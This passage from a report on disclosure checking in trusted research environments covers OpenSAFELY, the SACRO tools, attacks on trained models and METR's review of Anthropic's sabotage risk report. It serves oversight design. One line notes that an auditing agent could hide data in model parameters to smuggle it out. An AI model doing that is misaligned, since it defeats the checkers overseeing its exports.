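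### Why checkers send outputs back

OpenSAFELY also publishes approximate shares for the most common reasons for rejection, although it doesn't date them or give the number of rejections behind them:

| Problem | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Unrounded counts | About 30% |
| Too little context | About 25% |
| Small counts left in or wrongly removed | About 20% |
| Missing underlying data | About 10% |
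| Unsupported file type | About 10% |

These shares appear to include both outright refusals and files that researchers could correct. About half the rejections happen because researchers don't apply the rounding and removal rules properly. Another 45% involve requests that a checker can't easily assess because of a wrong file path, an obscure column name or a chart without its underlying numbers. These are percentages of rejections, not of hours spent, but they suggest that checkers seldom send work back over a subtle statistical question. Low counts and faulty attempts to hide them are also the most common problems at UK LLC, the service for long-running population studies.

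Unrounded counts can be hard to notice because researchers often round the counts in a table but calculate percentages from the original numbers. Suppose 13 of 41 patients needed surgery. The researcher rounds the counts to the nearest 5 and publishes them as 15 and 40, but gives the percentage as 31.7%. A reader knows that the first number lies between 13 and 17 and the second between 38 and 42. Of the 25 possible pairs, only 13 out of 41 gives 31.7%, so the percentage reveals the original counts. The researcher should have divided 15 by 40 and published 37.5%.

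Software can find the simpler mistakes. OpenSAFELY's *CSV data summaries in Airlock* explains that Airlock now shows checkers the smallest value in each column of a table and whether every value is divisible by 5. This would expose an unrounded 13 but not the 31.7%, because a correctly calculated percentage need not be divisible by 5 either. The checker still has to understand how the columns relate and repeat the calculation.

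OpenSAFELY once encouraged researchers to release finished charts, which kept the amount of released data small, but even correcting a label required another review. It now recommends releasing the table behind a chart. A table may contain more information, but its regular structure makes it easier to check, and researchers can edit the chart outside the secure environment without a new request. OpenSAFELY limits tables to 5,000 rows and files to 16 megabytes, and releases error logs only in exceptional circumstances.

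### Results that identify an organisation

Under OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* (October 2025), researchers cannot release information that could identify a patient, a doctor or a GP practice, even in a table that satisfies every rule about counts. The policy also covers Primary Care Networks, which are groups of neighbouring practices, and local authorities or smaller areas. Researchers who repeatedly request outputs that break the rules may lose access to the service.

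The checkers would reject a table showing that one named practice prescribed antibiotics to 4,000 patients. The count is far above the threshold, but the table identifies the practice. The older rules in OpenSAFELY's *Policies for Researchers* also bar results that identify integrated care boards, which plan local NHS services, but allow results for the much larger NHS England regions.

The policy gives no reason for protecting organisations. One likely reason is that OpenSAFELY depends on the trust of GPs, who remain legally responsible for their patients' records and might object if researchers could rank their practices. The restriction disadvantages the public, because a study can show patients that care varies between practices but not which ones do badly. A model enclave that gave developers similar protection could release a finding about unsafe behaviour only if nobody could tell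 whose model it concerned.

Researchers need NHS England's approval before they publish, even after the checkers have released their results. The Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025) treats this as a separate step. Researchers submit a nearly finished paper with final results and a lay summary, and point out anything contentious. NHS England mainly checks that the work matches the project's stated purpose, and usually replies within one or two weeks. OpenSAFELY describes NHS England as extremely supportive of all research so far.

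This approval still gives the body responsible for the data a say over papers that may criticise the health service. Researchers who use the ONS's Covid infection survey have some protection, because the ONS must not unreasonably withhold or delay its approval. OpenSAFELY's general publication rules place no such limit on NHS England.

### Disclosures that both checkers miss

None of these figures measures how many disclosive outputs both checkers approved by mistake. The reasons for rejection cover only problems that someone noticed. Differencing between projects is not among the common reasons, which may be because it is rare, because rounding prevents most of it, or because checkers miss it. OpenSAFELY's public log shows which jobs ran on the platform but does not help find mistakes in released outputs.

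OpenSAFELY's *Incident Management Policy* requires users and staff to report suspected breaches and near misses immediately. The person reporting and the rest of the project team must stop work on the project until OpenSAFELY allows them to resume. NHS England decides whether it needs to notify the data protection regulator, which it must do within 72 hours if people are likely to be at risk. The policy's examples include sharing unchecked results. They don't include the later discovery that an approved table was disclosive, but the policy's definition of a personal data breach is broad enough to cover it. The policy gives no count of incidents, and even a full count would omit cases where a reader recognised someone in a published table and didn't report it.

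OpenSAFELY could estimate how many problems both checkers miss by comparing their separate reviews. Suppose one checker finds 20 problems in a batch of requests and the other finds 16, 12 of which the first also found. The second checker caught 12 of the first checker's 20, or 60%. If that checker catches 60% of all problems, the 16 found imply a total of about 27. Together the checkers found 24, so both missed about three. The estimate would be too low if they tend to overlook the same things, which seems likely given their shared training. Airlock also deletes the current round of comments and resets the decisions when someone returns a request early, so some of the data for this comparison would be missing.

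A more direct test would be to mix made-up requests with known faults into the ordinary queue and count how many the checkers approve. Candidate checkers already assess sample requests in their exam, so OpenSAFELY has much of the material it would need.

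## The SACRO project and automated checking

About half of OpenSAFELY's rejections happen because a researcher has left in a small count or failed to round. SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) was a British project to build software that finds such mistakes while the researcher is still working and leaves the decision to release results to a person. The University of the West of England led it in 2023, with funding from DARE UK, a public programme that supports research on sensitive data. OpenSAFELY and four Scottish TREs took part.

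### Why checking became a bottleneck

Alves and Ritchie report in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* that the ONS handled about 2,000 release requests in 2010 with the equivalent of one full-time checker. Five people each set aside one day a week for checking but reported spending only two or three hours of it on the task. That works out at roughly 15 to 20 minutes per request.

The work has grown since then. According to DARE UK's *SOAR*, two people must now independently review every output from the hundreds of projects in the SRS. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) reports that a single output should take minutes to check, but researchers at some facilities wait ten days because of the volume of requests.

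Software for checking tables already existed, but statistical offices mainly used it for reports they produce repeatedly. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues) points out that someone has to write a separate description of each table for these programs. That effort may be worthwhile for an annual report, but not for a table a researcher makes once.

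Statistics Norway automated the whole release decision in its microdata.no service. The service blocks any output for which it has no rule and responds to all other requests immediately. Alves and Ritchie report that users like it, although its tables require at least 1,000 observations. That minimum would rule out many studies of rare diseases.

### From command to verdict

SACRO's main product is ACRO, a software package for researchers who work in Python, R or Stata. A researcher adds "acro" to the command she would have typed anyway, for example to make a table. ACRO then produces the table and tests it against limits that the TRE has written into a settings file. The default limits are:

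| Test | Default limit |
|---|---|
| People or firms behind each cell | At least 10 |
| Share of a total held by its two largest contributors | Less than 90% |
| Combined size of the smaller contributors, relative to the largest | At least 10% |
| Observations minus coefficients in a regression | At least 10 |
| Zeros in a table | Treated as disclosive |

Preen and colleagues demonstrate this with a table of average grant income, covering six years and four types of grant. Seven of the 24 cells fail. Six have too few contributors, and one of those also fails both dominance tests. The seventh has enough contributors, but the smaller contributions add up to too little to hide the largest.

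To check a table, ACRO builds extra versions of it. One contains the number of contributors in each cell, and others contain the results of the dominance tests. ACRO labels each cell "ok" or lists the tests it failed, and shows these labels to the researcher with her results. It can also blank out the failing cells, but this option is off by default.

The researcher can redesign a failed table, drop it or request an exception. When she finishes, ACRO prompts her to justify any failed output she still wants to release. It then saves the outputs with a report of the verdicts, her comments and her reasons. ACRO leaves the checker to assess the reasons. In one example from the paper, it records "Trust me, I'm a professor!" as an exception request.

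The checker opens this package in the SACRO Viewer, which OpenSAFELY developed. The viewer marks failing cells in red and shows which tests they failed. The checker approves or rejects each output and can overrule ACRO's recommendation. The viewer then packs only the approved files for release. Researchers can include files that ACRO cannot analyse, but the checker has to review those without its help.

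ACRO has an advantage over a human checker because it runs on the confidential records. A published total does not show how much each firm contributed, so a person looking at the table can hardly detect dominance. In the earlier example of ten firms, two had turnovers of 80 and 15 and the other eight shared 5. The total would pass the SRS's threshold of ten but fail both of ACRO's dominance tests, because the two largest firms account for 95% of the total and the other eight add up to 6.25% of the largest firm's turnover.

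TRE staff at SACRO's workshops rarely saw dominance as a problem because, they said, researchers deal with it before requesting an output. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020) says that researchers often ignore the dominance calculation. The staff may be right that dominance is rare outside business data, but they would seldom notice it in a finished table.

### Problems that a pass can hide

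A pass means only that an output has met a minimum set of tests. The version of ACRO that Preen and colleagues describe does not compare outputs with each other, so it would pass both regional counts, 214 and 208, even though the difference between them revealed six patients in one town. Preen and colleagues explain that TREs often lack clear rules for such comparisons, and that researchers would have to find the earlier outputs and supply more information about them. The team plans to flag risky combinations within a session and to build a library of past outputs.

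A library would help, but nobody could search every combination of outputs in it. If it held 10,000 outputs, comparing a new table with each of them would take 10,000 comparisons, with every pair about 50 million, and with every set of three about 167 billion. Green, Ritchie and Smith conclude that each organisation has to decide which outputs it is reasonable to compare, such as recent ones by the same researcher.

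The software would also need descriptions of what the variables mean. Suppose one survey gives a maximum salary of €25,000 for people aged 18 to 23 and €35,000 for those aged 18 to 24. Someone aged 24 must have earned €35,000. The software can infer this only if the descriptions specify that the first age group lies within the second. If the figures came from surveys several months apart, some people would have changed age group and the conclusion would no longer be certain.

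Hiding cells automatically can create a differencing problem too. When ACRO blanks out a cell in a table with totals, it recalculates the totals without that cell. The same adjustment failed in Ritchie's example of 40 residents, where a second table gave the true total.

Even within a single table, class disclosure is hard to check automatically. A program could block the statement that 0% of a group went to college, but a researcher could reveal the same fact without a zero by reporting that 37% left school with no qualifications and 63% gained school qualifications and nothing higher. By default, ACRO catches zeros in tables, including harmless ones, and leaves the checker to decide which to allow.

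### Low-review and high-review statistics

Researchers use too many kinds of statistic for anyone to write a separate rule for each. SACRO's guide for checkers therefore sorts them into 14 groups called statistical barns, or "statbarns". Statistics in the same barn have a similar mathematical form, carry the same risks and need the same remedies. A histogram and a table of counts both belong to the frequencies barn because they show how many people fall into each category, so ACRO can apply the same threshold to both.

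Most barns also fall into one of two classes. A checker can normally release a low-review statistic without studying its particular values, but must examine a high-review statistic each time. Preen and colleagues use the older terms "safe" and "unsafe":

| Review | Statbarns |
|---|---|
| Low | Regression and correlation coefficients; hypothesis tests; measures of shape, such as standard deviation; the mode; concentration ratios; the Gini coefficient |
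| High | Frequencies; means and totals; medians and quartiles; maxima and minima; odds and risk ratios; survival tables |
| Not yet classified | Linked tables; clusters |

A table of counts is high-review because each cell describes a particular group, which may contain one person. A regression coefficient summarises a relationship across the whole sample. If a researcher studies 150 people and reports that income rises by £400 with each year of age, many sets of incomes could produce that figure. A reader who knows one person's age cannot work out that person's income from the coefficient. Comparing two regressions whose samples differ by one person is also harder than subtracting two counts, because the reader needs precise information on the ages in both samples.

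An exception is a regression whose predictors are all categories, such as whether someone has a degree, and which includes every combination of them. Its coefficients give the same information as a table of averages. Suppose a researcher predicts income from degree status alone. The starting value is £30,000, the average for people without a degree, and the coefficient for having a degree is £45,000, so graduates earn £75,000 on average. If the sample contains only one graduate, releasing the coefficients discloses that person's income.

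ACRO's regression test would miss this. It subtracts the number of coefficients from the number of observations, to catch equations with so many coefficients that they nearly reproduce the data. With 150 people and two coefficients, the result is 148, far above the minimum of ten. Preen and colleagues plan to add a check on group sizes in such regressions. Until TREs have that check, a checker needs to look at which variables the regression uses before treating it as low-review.

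### Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens

Alves and Ritchie sort requests by how much work they create for the TRE, using categories from manufacturing:

| Type | Rough share of outputs | Example | Who should handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 80–90% | A small table that meets every rule of thumb | Software, or staff who can recognise the output and follow rules |
| Repeater | 10–20% | A graph, or a table with counts below the threshold | A statistically competent checker who understands the data |
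| Stranger | 1–2% | A new kind of statistic with no guidelines | A specialist who can assess it and write new guidelines |
| Alien | Not given | Individual records, quotations or video | A manager who can decide whether the TRE should release such material at all |

A TRE organised this way doesn't need a specialist to read every routine table. When a stranger appears, the specialist also decides how to treat that kind of output in future, so ideally each kind is a stranger only once. After seeing a heat map and a box plot for the first time, for example, the specialist might class heat maps as runners and box plots as repeaters. Alves and Ritchie also want researchers to discuss an unusual output with the TRE before producing it, so they don't spend weeks on something the TRE cannot release.

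The shares are estimates, and Alves and Ritchie don't say how many requests they are based on. Even if they are right, automating the runners would save less than 80–90% of checkers' time, because runners are the quickest to check. At OpenSAFELY, the few requests that took more than half an hour accounted for nearly a third of all reviewing time.

Somebody also has to sort the requests correctly. Ritchie's table of 12 rural residents, 92% of them white, would look like a runner because the group is large enough, although the percentage singles out the one resident who is not white.

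An auditing agent would send a very different mix of requests. If it attached fifty conversations to a finding, each would be a quotation and therefore an alien in this scheme. ACRO could check a table of how often the model failed, but a person would still have to read the conversations.

### Trials in working TREs

SACRO's developers first tested the software on public data, and partner TREs then tried it on both public and confidential data. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, gives the most detail about Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish TRE. Its staff ran SACRO on past projects whose outputs people had already checked, and concluded that it was as accurate as a human checker.

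This is encouraging, but the account does not give the number of outputs, the types of problem or the number of disagreements. If Grampian treated its checkers' earlier decisions as the correct answers, the software could match those decisions and still miss everything the checkers had missed. To find such mistakes, someone would have to examine the outputs again without relying on the checkers' or the software's verdicts.

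The trials also showed how hard it can be to install new software in a TRE. Grampian restricted Python in its main environment, so staff had to test the package in a separate one. Most early feedback on the viewer came from demonstrations because installation was slow. Smith and colleagues expected SACRO to be available in most British TREs before the end of 2025, but said this depended on removing obstacles for TREs and researchers.

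The ONS began a trial called SOAR in early 2025, with £46,760 from DARE UK, to compare ACRO with manual checking in the SRS and to see whether researchers could use the tool remotely. In an early update, DARE UK reported that the Python version and the viewer worked inside the SRS, but that the Stata and R versions had compatibility problems. Three outside organisations had agreed to test the tools.

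In 2026 DARE UK announced final reports from SOAR and five other projects. In its summary, DARE UK says that technology alone does not explain the remaining barriers to wider use, and points to governance, policy and coordination. The summary gives no figures for the disclosure risks that ACRO found or missed. The UK Data Service, which provides social and economic data to researchers, is running another trial, SOCRATES, which is due to finish in October 2026.

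### What software may decide

The consensus statement sets out eight principles for semi-automated checking. By the end of October 2023, twelve organisations and groups had adopted it, including the ONS, OpenSAFELY and OpenSAFELY's public panel. They agreed that anything leaving an organisation that holds confidential data should undergo some form of disclosure check.

Under the process described in the statement, software grades each output green, amber or red. Green means the software found no problem or has already fixed one, amber means a possible problem, and red means a definite one. If a table shows a single Asian man who has had a heart attack, the software grades it red, and the checker explains the problem to the researcher. A TRE may let the software hide or round figures before a person sees them, but the report must list these changes. At least one person then checks the output,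 whatever its grade.

The software can therefore change an output but cannot release it. A TRE that currently uses two checkers may replace one of them with software, which could make some mistakes less likely and others more likely. Suppose each person catches 90% of small counts and 30% of differencing problems, and that their mistakes are independent. The software catches 99% of small counts and no differencing problems:

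| Checkers | Small counts caught | Differencing problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 99% | 51% |
| One person and the software | 99.9% | 30% |

These numbers are invented, but ACRO does lack a differencing check. A TRE could reduce the loss by rounding all counts, as OpenSAFELY does, or by giving the remaining checker more time to look for earlier tables.

That checker may also pay less attention after seeing a green report. People consulted by SACRO raised this concern and wanted training to help checkers stay alert. A TRE could also hide the software's grade until the checker has made a first decision, though the software would then save less time.

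### Missing evidence on errors

The consensus statement recommends that TREs monitor how often people and software make mistakes. It suggests recording incidents or counting how often the first checker stops an output. That count mostly shows how many faulty outputs researchers submit. It would fall if researchers improved, but also if the first checker became careless.

No one appears to have published a figure for how often output checkers miss a disclosure or disagree with each other, and neither the consensus statement nor SACRO's final report gives one. Claims that ACRO makes checking safer are therefore based on its design and on general statements such as Grampian's. The claim that it saves time is stronger, since software can count the contributors to every cell almost instantly, but no figure for the hours saved in the trials has been published yet.

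There also appears to be no trial of a language model as an output checker published in 2025 or 2026. ACRO applies fixed rules that people can read, and the consensus statement does not count this as AI. The statement allows for AI in later versions but asks TREs to consider public concerns first.

A language model might help with tasks that ACRO leaves to people, such as reading a researcher's reasons for an exception or working out what an obscure column name means. But it might give different answers about the same table on different days, or explain a wrong answer convincingly. ACRO's verdicts are easier to verify because each is based on a named test that a checker can repeat. A useful first trial would be asking a language model to find pairs of tables that someone could subtract from each other, since ACRO does not look for them and human checkers have little time to.

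## Trained models, logs and free text

ACRO can check tables using their cell counts, but trained models, program logs and interview passages have no such counts, and checkers have much less guidance on how to review them. Most of an auditing agent's evidence would be of this kind. The agent might ask to export conversations, a log of its tests, or a small model it had trained to recognise unsafe replies.

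### How a model holds its training records

Suppose a researcher uses hospital records to train a machine-learning model that predicts which patients will survive, and asks to take it out of the research environment so that hospitals can use it. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* why it is misleading to compare such a model to a regression, which checkers can normally release without studying its values. A very large statistical model might have a hundred coefficients, but a machine-learning model can have millions of parameters in a file that nobody can read. It also has to make accurate predictions about individuals, whereas a statistical model usually describes a general relationship.

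Some models contain copies of patients' records. A nearest-neighbour model makes a prediction about a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to store all of those records. A support vector machine, another common type, stores a selection of them. Ritchie and colleagues reproduce the file of a very simple model, which includes all four of its training records. They warn that researchers may not realise a model contains records and that checkers cannot always tell the records from the parameters.

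Other models contain subtler traces of their training data. An overfitted model matches its training records so closely that it does worse on new ones. Its predictions may have noticeably higher confidence scores for patients in the training data than for similar patients outside it, and an outsider can use the difference to infer whose records were included.

GRAIMATTER, a project funded by DARE UK, studied these risks and published *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). One of its examples is of membership inference, in which an attacker works out that a person's record was in the training data. If a model that predicts the outcome of cancer treatment was trained only on people with cancer, anyone who can show that a politician's record was in the data has learned the diagnosis. Another example is of attribute inference, which fills in missing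 facts about a person. An attacker who knows that an MP is 62, smokes and has diabetes and asthma queries a model repeatedly and finds that the MP is probably overweight with slightly high blood pressure.

The GRAIMATTER team searched the literature and found no real data breach from a trained model. This is weak reassurance, because the team also noted that such models were only beginning to be used with health data. Earlier interviews with 14 British TREs and six abroad had found that none had a mature process for checking models.

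### What a membership inference test measures

In a membership inference test, a tester tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, is a leading method. The tester trains many stand-ins, called shadow models, on different samples of similar data. The tester uses them to estimate how large an error to expect on the record when a model has trained on it and when it has not, then compares the real model's error with both.

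Suppose shadow models trained without a patient's record give her actual outcome a probability of about 40%, while those trained with it give about 85%. If the real model gives 84%, her record was probably in the training data.

The average success rate can hide a serious privacy leak. Suppose a tester tries to identify which of 2,000 patient records were in a model's training data, and half of them were. The tester is confident about only 12 records, names all 12 as training records and is right about 11. If the tester guesses the rest at random, overall accuracy is only slightly above 50%. Yet 11 patients have lost their privacy, and picking 12 records at random would do as well only about once in 300 attempts. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, propose giving output checkers this kind of probability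 because it helps them tell a real leak from a lucky guess.

Preen and Smith also looked for ways to find risky models that take less computation. They studied tree-based models, which sort records into groups through a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60. For each combination of training settings, they split the data at random ten times and ran LiRA with 100 shadow models. If every attack needs its own shadow models, assessing one combination on one dataset requires training 1,000 shadow models.

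The riskiest settings on one dataset also tended to be the riskiest on others, so a TRE can warn researchers about them before training starts. More accurate models were not systematically riskier, which suggests researchers can often avoid risky settings without losing accuracy.

Preen and Smith then adapted three familiar output rules to trained models:

| Rule for tables and regressions | Version for a trained model |
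|---|---|
| At least ten more observations than coefficients | At least ten more training records than adjustable numbers in the model |
| A minimum number of people in each cell | A minimum number of training records that receive the same prediction |
| No unexplained zeros that reveal something about a whole group | No outcome with a predicted probability close to zero |

The second rule applies almost unchanged, because a decision tree divides people into groups just as a table does. The first is much harder to meet, since a neural network with a million adjustable numbers would need at least 1,000,010 training records. With a threshold of ten, a model trained on 1,000 records fails the third rule if it gives any outcome a probability below 1% (10 ÷ 1,000) for any record.

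A tree-based model that failed a combination of such checks was usually also vulnerable to LiRA, but some vulnerable models passed. The checks can therefore justify refusing a model, but passing them does not prove it is safe. The results cover only tree-based models, so they provide little evidence about the large neural networks behind chatbots.

### What researchers must do before releasing a model

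Under the GRAIMATTER recommendations, the researcher discusses the type of model and its intended use with the TRE before she trains anything, and the TRE sets aside some data that she never sees. When she asks to release the model, she supplies a description of its inputs and enough information about the training for staff to test it.

Staff then run the model on the data they set aside, to confirm that it behaves as she described. They read her code and check that the file is of an accepted type and much smaller than the training data. The size check is only partly reassuring, because a file a hundredth of the size could still hold a hundredth of the records. Finally, staff simulate membership and attribute inference attacks, and refuse the model if the risk exceeds the level agreed with the data owner.

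SACRO-ML is a set of free software tools for much of this work. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts. The first adds checks to the commands researchers already use for training and warns them about risky settings. For example, common decision tree software allows a final group to contain a single training record by default, which is equivalent to a table cell with one person in it. The TRE sets its own minimum in a file that researchers cannot change. The software also detects when a researcher changes a setting after training without retraining the model.

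The second part simulates attacks and writes a report for the checker. It includes LiRA and a harsher membership test, in which the simulated attacker learns from the model's outputs on records it knows were or were not in the training data. Few real attackers would know this much, but Smith and colleagues include the test because a TRE cannot control which new attacks someone may try after release and so needs a worst-case estimate.

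For attribute inference, SACRO-ML removes one value from a record and tries every possible replacement to see which makes the model most confident. It then divides how often this recovers the right value for training records by how often it does so for other records. Rates of 30% and 20%, for example, would give a ratio of 1.5. Any ratio above 1 suggests a leak, because the model can be used to infer more about its training records than general patterns would explain. For a quantity such as income, a guess within 10% counts as correct, the same margin as in the dominance rule.

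These tests don't deal well with deliberate concealment. Ritchie and colleagues consider it a real concern for trained models, although they dismiss it for ordinary statistics. A medical image may be valuable enough to steal whole, and a researcher could hide one among millions of parameters. They think staff might find the trick in the code, but that a researcher could easily disguise it. They know of no clear procedure for TRE managers to follow. An auditing agent could use the same method to smuggle something out.

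There is also no agreed standard for an approximate disclosure. Ritchie and colleagues show an image that was reconstructed from a model and differs from the original. A doctor who had treated an unusual tumour might still recognise an imperfect copy of the scan. Computer scientists tend to measure how often an attack succeeds, but data owners also worry about people believing, rightly or wrongly, that they have identified someone.

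### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Safe Researcher Training still describes disclosure control for machine learning as a developing area. It advises researchers to say in their application which models they will build and where they will send them, to give checkers enough information to test the models, and to be patient. HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, from the University of Dundee's TRE, suggests listing the methods considered for reducing disclosure risk, such as checks for overfitting.

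More systematic advice is starting to appear. The *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) sorts models by what they produce, much as statbarns group statistics by mathematical form. Staff can then identify the risks and remedies for a new kind of model by deciding which group it belongs to. For models that store records, researchers should either anonymise the training data or let only trusted users query the model through a controlled system. For other groups, staff have to simulate attacks to estimate the risk.

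*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the advice into 28 statements covering a project from design to release. It assigns each statement to a role, such as the researcher or the TRE operator, and marks it as something that person must, should or could do. It also proposes tiers of disclosure control based on how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data would be. The tiers would let a TRE spend less effort on low-risk models, but staff would still have to judge likelihood and sensitivity, and likelihood is hard to estimate when nobody has recorded an attack.

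### Releasing as little of a log as possible

A log records what a program did, including its warnings and errors. It can accidentally disclose data from a record, for example if an error message quotes a date of birth that the program failed to read. OpenSAFELY used to release logs containing researchers' results, but checkers struggled to separate the results from long warnings, and a single file could contain many results in awkward formats.

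Researchers must now save results separately in a standard format, such as a table, and read their logs inside the secure environment. They can request the release of a log in exceptional cases, for instance to discuss an error with a colleague who writes code for the project but has no access to the server. They must keep the data in it to a minimum, which in practice would mean copying out the error and the few lines needed to understand it.

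OpenSAFELY applies similar reasoning to web pages, which can combine text, charts and hidden code. It asks researchers to request the release of one only if they need the text and results together, and requires them to remove embedded scripts and supply each result as a separate file.

Charts can also carry hidden data. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service (HBS), which provides access to health records, requires charts to be flat images with nothing embedded. HBS (2026) prefers researchers to have the underlying counts cleared for release and then draw the chart outside the environment. If a checker needs a table to verify an output but the researcher doesn't need to release it, the researcher puts it in a separate file that stays inside. An auditing agent could likewise give a checker its full log but ask to export only a table of results. That would protect the log's contents, but outside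 readers would have to trust the checker's judgment that the log supports the table.

### Quotation, paraphrase and telling details

Checkers have even less help with interviews, case notes and other free text. The online guide *Qualitative Data* is largely blank because its authors know of almost no guidelines on protecting confidentiality in such outputs. It does reproduce a list from the US Census Bureau:

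| Material | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Names, places, dates and other proper nouns | Remove |
| Photographs, videos and voice recordings | Remove |
| Anything a reader could link to a public database | Remove |
| Descriptions such as age or occupation | Keep, unless other information would make the person unique |
| Direct quotations | Keep, if they contain no unique information |

*Issue Paper on Disclosure Review for Information Products with Qualitative Research Findings* (Pascale, Willimack and colleagues, 2020) explains why the bureau needed its own guidelines. In 2018 a committee discussed adding random noise to qualitative reports, and a legal request was made for the release of focus group transcripts. Pascale and colleagues consulted other federal agencies, four professional associations and the published literature, and found mostly general advice to remove names and protect confidentiality.

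They concluded that most methods for protecting tables don't suit qualitative research, though merging categories still works. In a report on 12 interviews, almost every count would fall below a threshold of ten, so hiding small counts would leave little to publish. Adding noise could change a count of two people who misunderstood a question to zero or four.

The bureau must also meet a federal standard requiring that outsiders be able to trace findings from interviews about survey questions back to the original data. Yet transcripts and key quotations remain confidential until reviewers clear them. An AI audit would face the same conflict, because the conversations that best support a finding may be the hardest to release.

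Software can help find obvious identifiers. UK Data Service's *Anonymisation for text data* offers a tool that highlights numbers and words beginning with a capital letter, since these are often dates, names or places. The tool doesn't change the text, so researchers decide what to replace. They mark each replacement in the text and keep a log of the changes, so readers can see where the wording has changed.

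Such a tool would find nothing in the sentence "my sister is the only midwife on the island", although it identifies the sister to anyone who knows which island the study covered. *What are the output disclosure control issues associated with qualitative data?*, by Green, Ritchie and colleagues, calls this deductive disclosure, in which the context reveals who someone is. It points out that existing guidance concentrates on direct identifiers and neglects contextual ones.

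Harmless details can also identify someone in combination. Suppose an interviewee lives in a town of 40,000 adults, where one in 100 is a nurse, one in 40 has twins and one in 20 uses a wheelchair. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of people who match all three is

40,000 × 1/100 × 1/40 × 1/20 = 0.5.

The interviewee is therefore probably the only match. A checker has to consider all the quotations from one person together, because each might mention only one of these details.

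The Census Bureau's list has no separate entry for paraphrase. Rewording a quotation stops readers from searching for the exact phrase online or recognising someone's way of speaking. But "a nurse with twins who uses a wheelchair" is just as identifying in the researcher's words as in the interviewee's. To protect her, the researcher has to drop or generalise a detail, perhaps by calling her a health worker. Paraphrase also weakens the evidence, since readers cannot judge whether the new wording is fair.

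Green and colleagues doubt that one set of rules could cover all qualitative material. They suggest considering what makes a particular output valuable. If a study of a video depends on body language, the researcher could remove the words but could not blur the person. An audit of how a chatbot responds to broken English would need the exact wording of users' messages, but probably not the users' home towns. When a senior politician's identity matters to the research, for example, *Qualitative Data* suggests asking permission to name the politician instead of trying to disguise the quotation.

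### When no rule fits

TREs have four main ways of handling outputs that their ordinary rules don't cover:

| Response | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | UK LLC lets no AI model leave | Outsiders cannot use or test the model |
| Ask for a simpler output | OpenSAFELY asks for a table instead of a log | Readers lose some of the evidence |
| Restrict the audience | DARE UK suggests hosting a model where approved users can query it | Someone has to run the service and control access |
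| Call in a specialist | DARE UK recommends experts who work across several TREs | Review is slow and expensive |

UK LLC's December 2025 policy bans researchers from taking out models of any type for any purpose, including testing them on other patients. Researchers may still bring models in and share code with other users inside. The policy is easy to enforce and will prevent leaks through exported models, but it also blocks harmless ones. It would be a poor precedent for audits if developers could refuse to release any evidence not covered by an established rule.

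A simpler output is often the best compromise when the detail adds little. A table may be enough to support an agent's claim that a model failed 12 of 50 tests, but if the agent claims that the model deceived a user, readers can't tell from a table whether the agent interpreted the conversation correctly.

Restricting who can see the evidence preserves more of it. DARE UK's recommendations would let a TRE host a model on a secure website, limit who can query it and how often, and have an outside party test those limits. Limits built into software that users install themselves are easier to break. Attackers could still learn from the model's answers, so a TRE may need to simulate attacks on a hosted model too.

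Specialist review works best when unusual outputs are rare. Ritchie and colleagues expect a machine-learning project to produce one definitive model after much internal testing, so a TRE has time to examine it in detail. An auditing agent could attach fifty conversations to every finding, and a specialist who spent ten minutes on each conversation would need more than eight hours to review an export request with a single finding.

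## METR's reports on AI companies

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks. AI companies have shown its staff unreleased models, internal data and unredacted documents, and METR has published its conclusions. Its reports are probably the closest precedent for releasing an auditing agent's findings. TRE staff work from standing rules, whereas METR negotiates terms with each company. The company usually decides which of its confidential information can be made public.

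METR did its earliest work for AI companies under non-disclosure agreements. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it describes its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots and asks readers not to regard them as audits. By 2025 it could at least tell readers what kind of material was missing from a report. After METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. According to Sato, none of them affected METR's conclusions.

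### Checking Anthropic's redactions

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions the model might take on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. On 11 February the company gave a small METR team the full draft, with its proposed redactions marked. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, and it asked for more information on over two dozen points.

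METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) sets out four criteria for judging the redactions: their general nature and extent, whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public, whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency, and whether any were material to METR's disagreements with the report. METR (2025) had applied the same criteria to an earlier Anthropic report and found its redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

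The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions:

| Anthropic's reason | Passages | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property protection | 3 | Appropriate label |
| Intellectual property protection | 1 | Contains no intellectual property, but is commercially sensitive |
| Public safety | 1 | "Public safety and operational security" would be more appropriate |

METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would do little to improve the public's understanding of the risk. Its one reservation was that Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage, which the review does not identify, with little downside. Unlike OpenSAFELY's checkers, METR could only give its opinion of what Anthropic had removed.

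That opinion is still useful because readers of Anthropic's public report can see that five passages are missing and why Anthropic says it removed them, but they can't check whether those reasons are true without reading the passages.

### Facts that Anthropic shared in private

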